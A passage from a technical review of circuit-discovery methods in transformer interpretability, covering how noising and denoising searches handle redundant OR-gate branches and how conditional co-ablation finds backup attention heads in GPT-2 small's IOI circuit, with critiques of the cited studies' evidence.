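|---|---|---|
| AND | All inputs | Any one input |
| OR | Any one input | All inputs |
| Adder | All inputs | All inputs |

Completeness here means that removing the circuit does as much damage as possible, and for an AND gate one input is enough.

Their method searches for a circuit that satisfies both requirements. Let p(S) be the model's predictions when the connections in S carry clean signals and all others carry corrupted ones, and let D be the divergence between two sets of predictions. The objective is then to choose a circuit C, within a size limit, that minimises

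D(p(M), p(C)) + D(p(∅), p(M \ C))

The first term is ordinary faithfulness. The second starts from a fully corrupted run, restores everything outside the circuit, and asks for the output not to change. In the simple gates, adding the effects of noising and denoising gives every input the same score:

| Gate | Noising one input | Denoising one input | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| AND | 4 | 0 | 4 |
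| Adder | 2 | 2 | 4 |

A greedy search that uses the sum therefore keeps both branches of the OR gate, whichever it tests first. It needs about twice as many measurements as before, whereas the number of possible combined knockouts grows exponentially with the number of connections.

Chen and colleagues adapted each method slightly differently. In ACDC, they add the two rises in divergence and compare the sum with the threshold. In EAP, they add the two gradient estimates. Training Edge Pruning, a mask method, on both terms at once made the gradients interfere with each other, so Chen and colleagues train two masks separately and average them. Ideally, an adder input then gets a value of 1, but an OR branch that the noising mask omitted gets only 0.5 and may still be left out if the size limit is tight.

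Comparing the two circuits also sorts the connections by gate type. Connections found only by noising count as AND inputs, those found only by denoising as OR inputs, and those found by both as adder inputs.

### Results on GPT-2 small

Chen and colleagues tested the method on three tasks: IOI, completing a year with a later one, and a grammatical task in which "Many girls insulted" should continue with "themselves". They used ACDC, EAP and Edge Pruning to find circuits of 100, 200, 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 connections.

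To check the sorting, they removed one or two connections into the same component on the IOI task, 30 times for each component. Removing two did about as much damage as removing one for AND gates, but much more for adders. Removing one input to an OR gate had little effect, but the sorting almost guarantees this, since it labels a connection as OR only if noising did not select it.

They then removed whole circuits from the model. At every circuit size, removing a circuit found with both noising and denoising hurt the model's performance more than removing one found with noising alone. The difference was largest for EAP, as one would expect from the slopes in the toy gate.

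The combined circuits also varied less between runs. For each setting, Chen and colleagues extracted 30 circuits with different random seeds and counted the connections that were in one circuit of a pair but not the other. The table shows how much this average count fell on the IOI task when they added denoising:

| Connections in each circuit | ACDC | EAP | Edge Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.4 | 0.6 | 8.4 |
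| 1,000 | 21.8 | 4.7 | 89.6 |
| 5,000 | 127 | 14.5 | 509.5 |

The differences between methods support the theory. ACDC and Edge Pruning each keep an arbitrary branch, so their randomness can fall further than that of EAP, which consistently drops both branches. Suppose two ACDC runs disagree about a two-branch gate half the time, and each disagreement adds two to the count. Each such gate then contributes 1 on average, so a fall of 3.4 would correspond to three or four OR gates in a 100-connection circuit.

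These figures measure how much the variation fell, but not how much remains. Two circuits of n connections can differ by at most 2n, so the fall for ACDC is only 1.7% of the maximum at 100 connections and 1.3% at 5,000. Chen and colleagues attribute the larger counts in larger circuits to more OR gates, but for ACDC the increase is roughly proportional to circuit size. Adding a second measurement might also make the choice of connections with borderline effects more consistent, whether or not they belong to OR gates. Running two noising measurements on different prompts and adding them would be a useful control.

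Faithfulness hardly changed for ACDC and Edge Pruning. Chen and colleagues' theory predicts this, since a second OR branch adds nothing to faithfulness, so the lack of a gain is little evidence of whether the method found real branches. They concede that it makes it difficult to demonstrate that their circuits are better than existing ones, and describe the contribution as largely theoretical. Faithfulness did improve for EAP, which can lose the whole gate.

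### Which heads form OR gates

To see what the gates do, Chen and colleagues looked up the heads in the gates that ACDC found on the IOI task in Wang and colleagues' circuit. Nearly every OR gate combines inputs from heads of the same class. For instance, an S-inhibition head receives OR inputs from several induction heads, and a backup name mover from several S-inhibition heads. AND gates usually combine inputs from different classes, such as S-inhibition and induction heads feeding a name mover.

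This fits the fact that all of Wang and colleagues' greedy sets include induction heads, since a model with interchangeable induction heads could more easily compensate for losing one than a circuit that omits some of them could.

Adders often combine early and late layers, and they contribute most to the output. The three name movers in the IOI circuit feed the output through an adder, because their contributions to the logits add up. This classification therefore does not count them as inputs to an OR gate, although they are the heads in that circuit best known for compensating for one another.

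### A missing branch can still pass

Like Yu and colleagues, Chen and colleagues measure completeness by removing the whole circuit instead of using matched knockouts. Like DiscoGP, their method searches for circuits that do well on this measure, since the second term of its objective favors circuits whose removal leaves the model in its corrupted state. The greater damage after removal therefore confirms that the optimization worked, but it isn't independent evidence that the circuits contain every branch.

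In their own toy model, a missing branch can hide behind the connections it shares with the rest of the circuit. Inputs A₁ and A₂ feed an AND gate B₁, inputs A₃ and A₄ feed an OR gate B₂, and B₁ and B₂ feed an adder that produces the output. There are six connections in all. Let each of the two gates contribute 2 to F, and let the circuit contain every connection except the one from A₄ to B₂:

| Test | Circuit | Model | Result |
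|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 4 | 4 | Faithful |
| Whole circuit removed | 0 | 0 | Passes the removal test |
| Only the connection from A₃ to B₂ removed | 2 | 4 | Gap of 2 |

Removing the circuit also removes the connections from B₁ and B₂ to the output, so the surviving branch has no way to reach it.

For the same reason, the second corollary doesn't hold for this toy model, which Chen and colleagues use to illustrate it. Removing just the two connections that lead into the adder does equal damage, although they say the smallest set for completeness needs five of the six connections. Their proof assumes that each gate feeds the output directly, but neither B₁ nor B₂ does.

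### Problems with the sorting

The rule for sorting connections into gates mislabels one branch of each OR gate when applied to ACDC's results. ACDC keeps one branch of each OR gate under noising and all of them under denoising. The rule classifies the branch kept both times as an adder input, so a two-branch OR gate appears as one OR connection and one adder connection. Edge Pruning has the same problem, but EAP does not because it finds no OR branches under noising.

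The sorting also depends on the relative size of the two circuits. If the noising circuit is much larger, it contains adder inputs that the denoising circuit is too small to include, and the rule mislabels them as AND. Chen and colleagues compared a noising circuit of 100 connections with denoising circuits of 60 to 140 on the IOI task. Errors were acceptably low when the sizes were about equal, so they assumed equal sizes in all their experiments.

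But if the two circuits are exactly the same size, noising and denoising must each find the same number of connections that the other misses, so the rule labels as many inputs AND as OR, whatever the model contains. Suppose a model has 20 adder inputs, ten OR inputs and no AND gates, and each circuit is limited to 20 connections. With the effects from the simple gates, an ideal noising score selects the 20 adder inputs. Denoising selects the ten OR inputs, which have larger effects, and only ten of the adder inputs, so the rule labels the other ten adder inputs AND. The assumption of equal sizes may therefore partly explain the near-equal numbers of AND and OR connections that Chen and colleagues report for ACDC.

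### Different circuits, one mechanism?

If OR gates make the choice of branch arbitrary, two very different circuits can describe the same model. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* examines how often ACDC produces such pairs on a task where the model continues a sequence of tokens that appeared earlier in the prompt. The tokens came from four frequency bands, from rarer to more common words, plus a mixed control. Extracting three circuits for each of these five conditions in each of five Pythia models gave 75 circuits.

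Even circuits from the same band varied greatly. In the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, only 21–27% of connections recurred in all three extractions. Yet across the five models, a circuit's accuracy on data from another extraction averaged between 99.0% and 101.7% of its accuracy on its own data. ACDC selected some connections for only one band, but adding them to a shared core helped the other bands 81–97% as much as it helped that band.

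The researchers also checked that their tests could detect two real mechanisms. They trained small transformers in which a cue token determined whether to copy from the prompt or answer from a memorised table. In six models, separate ablations confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and the memorised answers on MLPs. Circuits for the same rule shared 79% of their combined connections, while circuits for different rules shared 21%. The parts specific to one rule did not help with the other.

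This is good evidence that circuits that look different can compute the same thing. It is weaker evidence for a single mechanism, because two redundant routes that implement the same rule would also pass the transfer tests. In the control, however, the two routes implemented different rules.

Removing a circuit left the model with 0% accuracy in 69 of the 75 cases and at most 0.44% in the rest. Two fully separate routes are therefore unlikely, but redundant branches that share later connections could still exist. The researchers distinguish three sources of variation: unstable extraction, several equally good small circuits, and redundancy in the model. They find direct support for the first two and say the third is consistent with their results but not shown. Settling whether the model has redundant branches would require knocking out several of the circuits together.

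Connections that appeared in all five conditions recovered 71% of the full circuit's accuracy in the smallest model but only 14% in the largest. Connections that appeared in at least three conditions recovered nearly all of the accuracy in the four larger models. This pattern looks very much like the result of choosing between redundant branches. If five searches each pick one of two equivalent branches at random, the chance that all five pick the same one is 1 in 16. The strict intersection therefore usually contains neither branch, while a majority vote always contains exactly one.

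For the same reason, the study's advice to run at least three extractions and keep the connections that most of them select can leave the circuit incomplete. Voting filters out noise, but it also removes the second branch. With three equivalent branches and three runs, there is a 22% chance that each run picks a different branch, so no branch gets a majority. Taking the union of the runs would keep every branch that any run found, but also more noise. Finding every branch of a gate with ten equally likely branches would take about 29 runs on average, and each of the study's 75 extractions took roughly ten GPU-hours.

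### Connections that are not AND, OR or adder inputs

Chen and colleagues state that any circuit is a combination of AND, OR and adder gates, but this doesn't follow from their definitions of the gates. Components can also inhibit one another. ACDC has trouble finding the negative name movers. It never found them when it searched for a high logit difference, presumably because removing them raises that difference. With KL divergence, it found them only at very low thresholds, together with many heads outside the 26-head circuit.

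Suppose component n halves the effect of component a, much as copy-suppression head 10.7 counteracts the name movers, so that F = 4a(1 − 0.5n). Noising and denoising give these changes in F:

| Component | Noising | Denoising | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | −2 | +4 | Adder |
| n | +2 | 0 | AND |

The combined search would keep both components, which is better than searching for a high logit difference. But the labels are wrong. An AND input should be necessary for the behaviour, whereas removing n doubles it.

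Dormant backups are a more serious problem because the search can miss them entirely. Suppose b stays silent while a works and supplies the full effect when a is gone. Neither noising nor denoising detects b, so its combined score is 0 and the search drops it, whatever order it tests components in. Component a has no effect under noising and an effect of 4 under denoising, so it appears to be the only input to an OR gate. Researchers could infer from this that something else in the model can replace a, but they couldn't tell which component it is.

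## Finding backups by ablating components again after a knockout

An obvious way to find the silent backups that noising and denoising both miss is to knock out the heads they stand in for and then test everything else again. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to rank heads. The researcher supplies a set S of components already known to matter, such as the three name movers. The method ablates each head outside S twice, once with S working and once with S knocked out, and ranks the heads by how much their effect grows when S is knocked out.

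Knocking out only S leaves the rest of the circuit running, so backups that share the circuit's earlier parts can still work. In the deletion test by Punzo and colleagues, it was not certain that they could.

### The score

Let z₀ be the intact model's logits for every token in the vocabulary, and let z_A be the logits after knocking out the set A. The effect of removing head u is

- δ_u = z₀ − z_{u} while S is working
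- δ_{u|S} = z_S − z_{S∪{u}} after S is gone

and the score is

score(u) = E(δ_{u|S}) − E(δ_u)

E measures the size of a change in the logits. It is the variance of the change across the vocabulary, weighted by the probability the intact model gives each token and averaged over prompts. A change that raises every logit equally counts as zero, because it leaves the model's predictions the same. Changes to very unlikely tokens barely count. The method does not require the correct answers.

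If only two answers are possible, E reduces to p(1 − p)d², where p is the intact model's probability of the correct answer and d is the change in the logit difference. In the simple gates F is 4, so p is 0.982. With S = {a}, component b gets these scores:

| Gate | Fall in F from removing b, with a | Fall in F from removing b, without a | Score of b |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 0 | 4 | +0.28 |
| AND | 4 | 0 | −0.28 |
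| Adder | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The adder input always matters, yet it scores 0, the same as an irrelevant component. This is because the method measures only how much a component's importance grows after the knockout.

### Why the intact model may not be enough

Gong and colleagues prove that some measurements of the intact model cannot distinguish a backup b from an irrelevant component n. Their example has the logits

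z = z_base + [q + (1 − q)b]·w

where q is 1 while S works and 0 after a knockout, and w is a fixed change to the logits, such as one that favours "Mary". Both b and n have an activation of 1, but n does not appear in the formula.

While q is 1, the formula multiplies b by zero, so neither removing b nor slightly changing its activation has any effect. The same is true of n, so any score based on a component's activation, its slope and the effect of removing it must be the same for b and n. After S is knocked out, b supplies all of w, so removing b deletes w, while removing n still has no effect.

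When q and b are each 0 or 1, the expression in brackets equals max(q, b), which is an OR gate. The activation of b is always 1 and only its effect is missing, although Gong and colleagues call it dormant. The example therefore fits a parallel branch at least as well as a standby, and the score cannot distinguish the two.

### Adding up the interactions with S

Their other result concerns the interactions between knockouts that Vaidyanathan and colleagues also analysed. The change in u's effect is the sum of every interaction I that involves u and at least one member of S:

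δ_{u|S} − δ_u = Σ I(R ∪ {u}), over all non-empty subsets R of S

This follows because δ_{u|S} is the effect of knocking out S and u together minus the effect of knocking out S alone. Interactions that do not involve u appear in both effects, so they cancel.

With three name movers, each candidate has seven such interactions: one with each name mover, one with each pair and one with all three. Conditional co-ablation measures their sum without separating them. For the 141 other heads in GPT-2 small, it needs 283 runs besides the run of the intact model. Measuring only the interactions with single name movers would need 567. Scoring the 1,024 heads of Llama 3.1 8B on 48 prompts took six minutes on one GPU.

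The formula is exact for the change in logits, but interactions with opposite signs can cancel in the sum. It also leaves out interactions with components outside S. In the three-branch gate F = 4·max(a, b, c) with S = {a}, both b and c score 0, because each maintains the output when the other is ablated. Adding b to S would reveal c as a backup, but the ranking gives no reason to add b. The method works best on backups that each supply only part of the missing effect.

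### What happens when the name movers go

Gong and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 small with the three name movers as S. They used zero ablation and four samples of 96 IOI prompts, all from one sentence template. The table shows how much each group of heads contributes directly to the logit difference:

| | Intact model | Without the name movers |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 2.52 | 0 |
| Eight documented backups | 0.57 | 1.68 |
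| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |
| Model's logit difference | 2.57 | 2.29 |

After the knockout, the backups' contribution almost triples, rising by 1.11, and the logit difference falls by only 0.28. But the other heads' contribution rises by 1.17, so the documented backups explain only about half of the compensation. Part of the other heads' gain probably comes from the negative name movers, which McDougall and colleagues found to suppress the answer less after the same knockout.

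Removing groups of heads shows the redundancy more directly:

| Heads removed | Sum of single effects | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Eight backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

The joint effect of ablating all eleven components is 1.9 times the sum of their single effects, whereas for a random set of the same size the joint effect is about equal to the sum. The cross-interaction between the groups is 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30 = 0.72, which is positive, as we would expect if the groups are partly redundant. *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (Ye, 2026) reports a much larger mismatch in transformers trained on simple algorithmic tasks, where removing a group of early components together did 14 times the damage that single removals predicted.

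Without the eleven heads, GPT-2 small keeps a logit difference of about 1.27, half the original. In Wang and colleagues' minimality table, the 26-head circuit's logit difference falls to 0.41 after it loses the same eleven heads and the two negative name movers. The numbers aren't directly comparable because the prompts, the ablation and the sets of heads removed differ, but they suggest that something outside the circuit still favours the right name after both classes of copying heads are gone.

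Gong and colleagues also weakened the name movers in steps. The average effect of removing a backup rose almost in a straight line:

| Reduction in the name movers' output | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average effect of removing one backup | 0.047 | 0.062 | 0.076 | 0.090 | 0.104 |

There is no sign of a switch, which fits the gradual response in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*.

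### Recovering the documented backups

The main test is whether the ranking puts the eight documented backups above the other 133 heads. ROC-AUC is the chance that a random documented backup ranks above a random head from the rest, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Basis of the ranking | State of the model | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of removing the head | Intact | 0.603 |
| Best gradient-based score | Intact | 0.665 |
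| Effect of removing the head | Name movers removed | 0.758 |
| Growth in that effect (conditional co-ablation) | Both | 0.941 |
| Growth in the best gradient-based score | Both | 0.938 |
| Ratio of the effect after to the effect before | Both | 0.984 |
| Output size correlated with the name movers' | Intact | 0.93 |
| Attention to the correct name | Intact | 0.96 |

The 94% figure given earlier for backup heads comes from ranking heads by how much their effect grows after the knockout. Ranking them only by their effect after the knockout gives 76%. Comparing effects before and after the knockout matters more than how one measures them, since the gradient-based version does almost as well.

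The last two rows limit what the proof means in practice. The proof covers scores that treat each head in isolation, and it assumes that a backup and an irrelevant head can have identical activations. In GPT-2 small, the backups attend to the correct name and tend to be active on the same prompts as the name movers, so researchers who know what to look for can find most of them without a knockout. The 0.665 is the best result among standard attribution scores, not among all possible measurements of the intact model.

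Despite its AUC of 0.941, the difference ranks only four of the eight backups among the first eight heads and six among the first 20. The ratio ranks between five and six in the first eight and all eight in the first 20. Gong and colleagues still prefer the difference because the interaction formula applies to it and it avoids dividing by effects close to zero.

Missing some documented backups may not be a mistake, though. Heads 9.0, 10.1 and 10.10 hardly respond to the loss of the name movers, so a perfect test of takeover should rank them low.

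Head 11.2 shows a more serious problem. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that removing the name movers changes its effect on the logit difference from −0.36 to +0.24, so it switches from harming the task to helping. But E squares the effect, and by the logit difference alone the square falls from 0.13 to 0.06, so the head would look less important than before. The real score uses the whole vocabulary and might still pick the head up, but a higher score doesn't show that a head has become more useful.

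### Removing the wrong heads

Any large knockout might make late heads more important. To rule this out, Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in damage to task performance, change in the output and depth in the model. On new prompts, using these sets as S gave an average AUC of 0.40, against about 0.94 for the name movers, so the result depends on which heads are removed.

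*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) calls for this kind of control. It argues that ablating a head does not by itself show that the head has a specific role, and that researchers need held-out controls to separate a repeatable effect from general disruption.

Other checks were also favourable:

- S can be incomplete. Supplying only one of the three name movers still gave 0.94.
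- Unrelated heads in S do more harm. Adding one lowered the AUC to 0.92, and adding four lowered it to 0.74.
- Depth explains little. Among heads in layers 9 to 11, where all the backups are, the AUC was 0.91.
- Fixing the scale of the normalisation steps at their intact values raised the AUC to 0.98, so the rescaling that Rushing and Nanda described does not create the result.

Wang and colleagues identified the backups by removing the name movers, so using their labels to test this method is somewhat circular. Gong and colleagues therefore made a second list from the intact model alone, choosing heads that attend to the correct name and can copy it but contribute little. The list contains three documented backups plus heads 11.1 and 11.6. Conditional co-ablation recovered it with an AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.44 for single ablation. I find this more convincing than the main result, although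 it is a small test with only five heads.

### Completeness for one knockout

Gong and colleagues also ask whether adding the heads they find makes the circuit respond to the loss of S as the model does. In the notation used for matched knockouts, their incompleteness measure is

D(C) = |[F(M) − F(M \ S)] − [F(C) − F(C \ S)]|

The first bracket is the model's loss from removing S, and the second is the circuit's. Unlike the original incompleteness score, D excludes any gap that existed before the knockout, so it equals the size of the cross-interaction between S and everything outside the circuit. For a circuit C = {a} that omits b, with S = {a}, D is 4 for both the OR gate and the AND gate. It is 0 for the adder, even though the circuit is missing half the adder's behaviour.

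D also covers only one choice of K, but the original criterion requires every subset. A small D is therefore not evidence about the greedy sets on which the 26-head circuit failed.

In the table below, each selection method adds eight heads to a primary circuit that lacks the backups. For the last column, Gong and colleagues instead removed the name movers and the eight selected heads from the full model. The column shows how far the resulting logit difference was, on average per prompt, from its value after removing the name movers and the real backups.

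| Circuit | D | Distance from the real backup knockout |
|---|---|---|
| Primary circuit | 0.47 | – |
| Documented circuit | 0.30 | 0 |
| Primary, plus heads with the most growth | 0.24 | 0.99 |
| Primary, plus heads with the largest effect after the knockout | 0.18 | 1.71 |
| Primary, plus heads with the best gradient-based score | 0.31 | 2.70 |
| Primary, plus random heads | 0.50 | 1.24 |

Wang and colleagues' figures give a similar value for the documented circuit. Removing the name movers lowered their circuit's score by 0.51 and the model's by about 0.18, which makes D about 0.33. In both studies, the 26-head circuit's score therefore falls more than the model's.

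The heads found by co-ablation halve D. But the rival selection with the lowest D contains only one documented backup, and the gradient-based selection, which contains none, does almost as well as the documented circuit. A low D means that the circuit's total loss is about right, and heads with quite different roles can produce that result.

The knockout comparison was meant to show which selection resembles the real backups. The distance of 0.99 for Gong and colleagues' selection is large, although they describe it as a close match. Removing the name movers alone leaves the logit difference at 2.29, and also removing the real backups lowers it to about 1.27. Selecting no heads would therefore give a distance of at least 1.02, barely worse than the selected heads, while random heads give 1.24. The selection does better on the full output distribution, with a KL divergence of 0.17 from the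 real knockout, compared with 0.47 for random heads.

Gong and colleagues found better evidence that the selected heads take part in the repair. After removing the name movers, they held the selected heads at their intact outputs so that the heads couldn't respond to the removal. The logit difference fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.57 for the documented backups and 0.27 for random heads. But holding heads chosen by co-activation caused a larger fall, 1.97, so the size of the fall doesn't identify the backups either.

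### Other mechanisms and models

No other circuit has documented backups to check the method against, so Gong and colleagues measured repair directly. They knocked out S, kept one head's output at its value in the intact model, and recorded how much further performance fell. They did this for four choices of S, with three forms of prompt for each, and compared the results with the co-ablation ranking on separate prompts.

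| Heads in S | Average rank correlation with measured repair |
|---|---|
| Name movers | 0.204 |
| Induction heads | 0.193 |
| S-inhibition heads | 0.066 |
| Duplicate token heads | 0.030 |

Eleven of the 12 correlations were positive, but the average was only 0.123, with a 95% interval from 0.047 to 0.201. Most heads presumably do almost no repair, so their order is largely noise, which would keep the correlation low. The correlation is only 0.204 even for the name movers, where the same score recovers the documented backups well. In other cases, the ranking is useful at most for choosing which heads to investigate.

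The experiment on eight other models, with up to 8 billion parameters, tested induction heads on text in which a random sequence appears twice. The researchers took each model's four strongest induction heads as S, used each method to choose ten more heads, and removed all 14. In every model, choosing the ten heads by co-ablation did 1.9 to 22.5 times as much damage as choosing them at random.

But choosing heads by their single-ablation effects also beat choosing them at random in all eight models, and did more damage than co-ablation in three of them. Averaged across model families, the best gradient-based method did 6.86 times as much damage as random selection, slightly more than co-ablation's 6.70. A method can also score well on this test by finding any heads that matter for the task, whether or not they were backups. The results show that co-ablation works on larger models, but not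 that it finds backups there better than simpler methods do.

### Co-activation as a shortcut

Co-activation found the IOI backups almost as well as a second round of ablations, but *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (Xu, 2026) shows that skipping that round is risky. Xu grouped heads whose attention tends to become focused on the same inputs, then ablated each group and compared the damage with that from five random sets of the same size. In two ordinary models of about 1 billion parameters, all four groups tested did more damage than the random sets, though one only weakly. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts, the best candidate group passed a careful statistical check, but ablating it improved the model's predictions.

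In Pythia 1B, one of the ordinary models, removing a group of nine heads lowered the correct token's logit by 3.00 but raised the loss by only 0.05. Xu interprets this as a sign of redundant pathways in later layers. A simpler explanation is that the other logits fell by about as much, which would leave the probabilities nearly unchanged. Such a shift would not affect the measure E. Testing the later heads again after removing the nine would check for redundancy more directly.

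### Choosing S

To use conditional co-ablation, researchers must know which components to remove first. This was easy for the IOI task because the name movers were already known, but there is no such starting point for a strict OR gate. Gong and colleagues leave finding this initial set, S, as a separate problem. Co-activation might help by suggesting groups of components to knock out together.

For the 26-head circuit, the greedy sets that Wang and colleagues left unexplained are good candidates for S. With one of them as S, scoring the 118 heads outside the circuit would take 237 runs.
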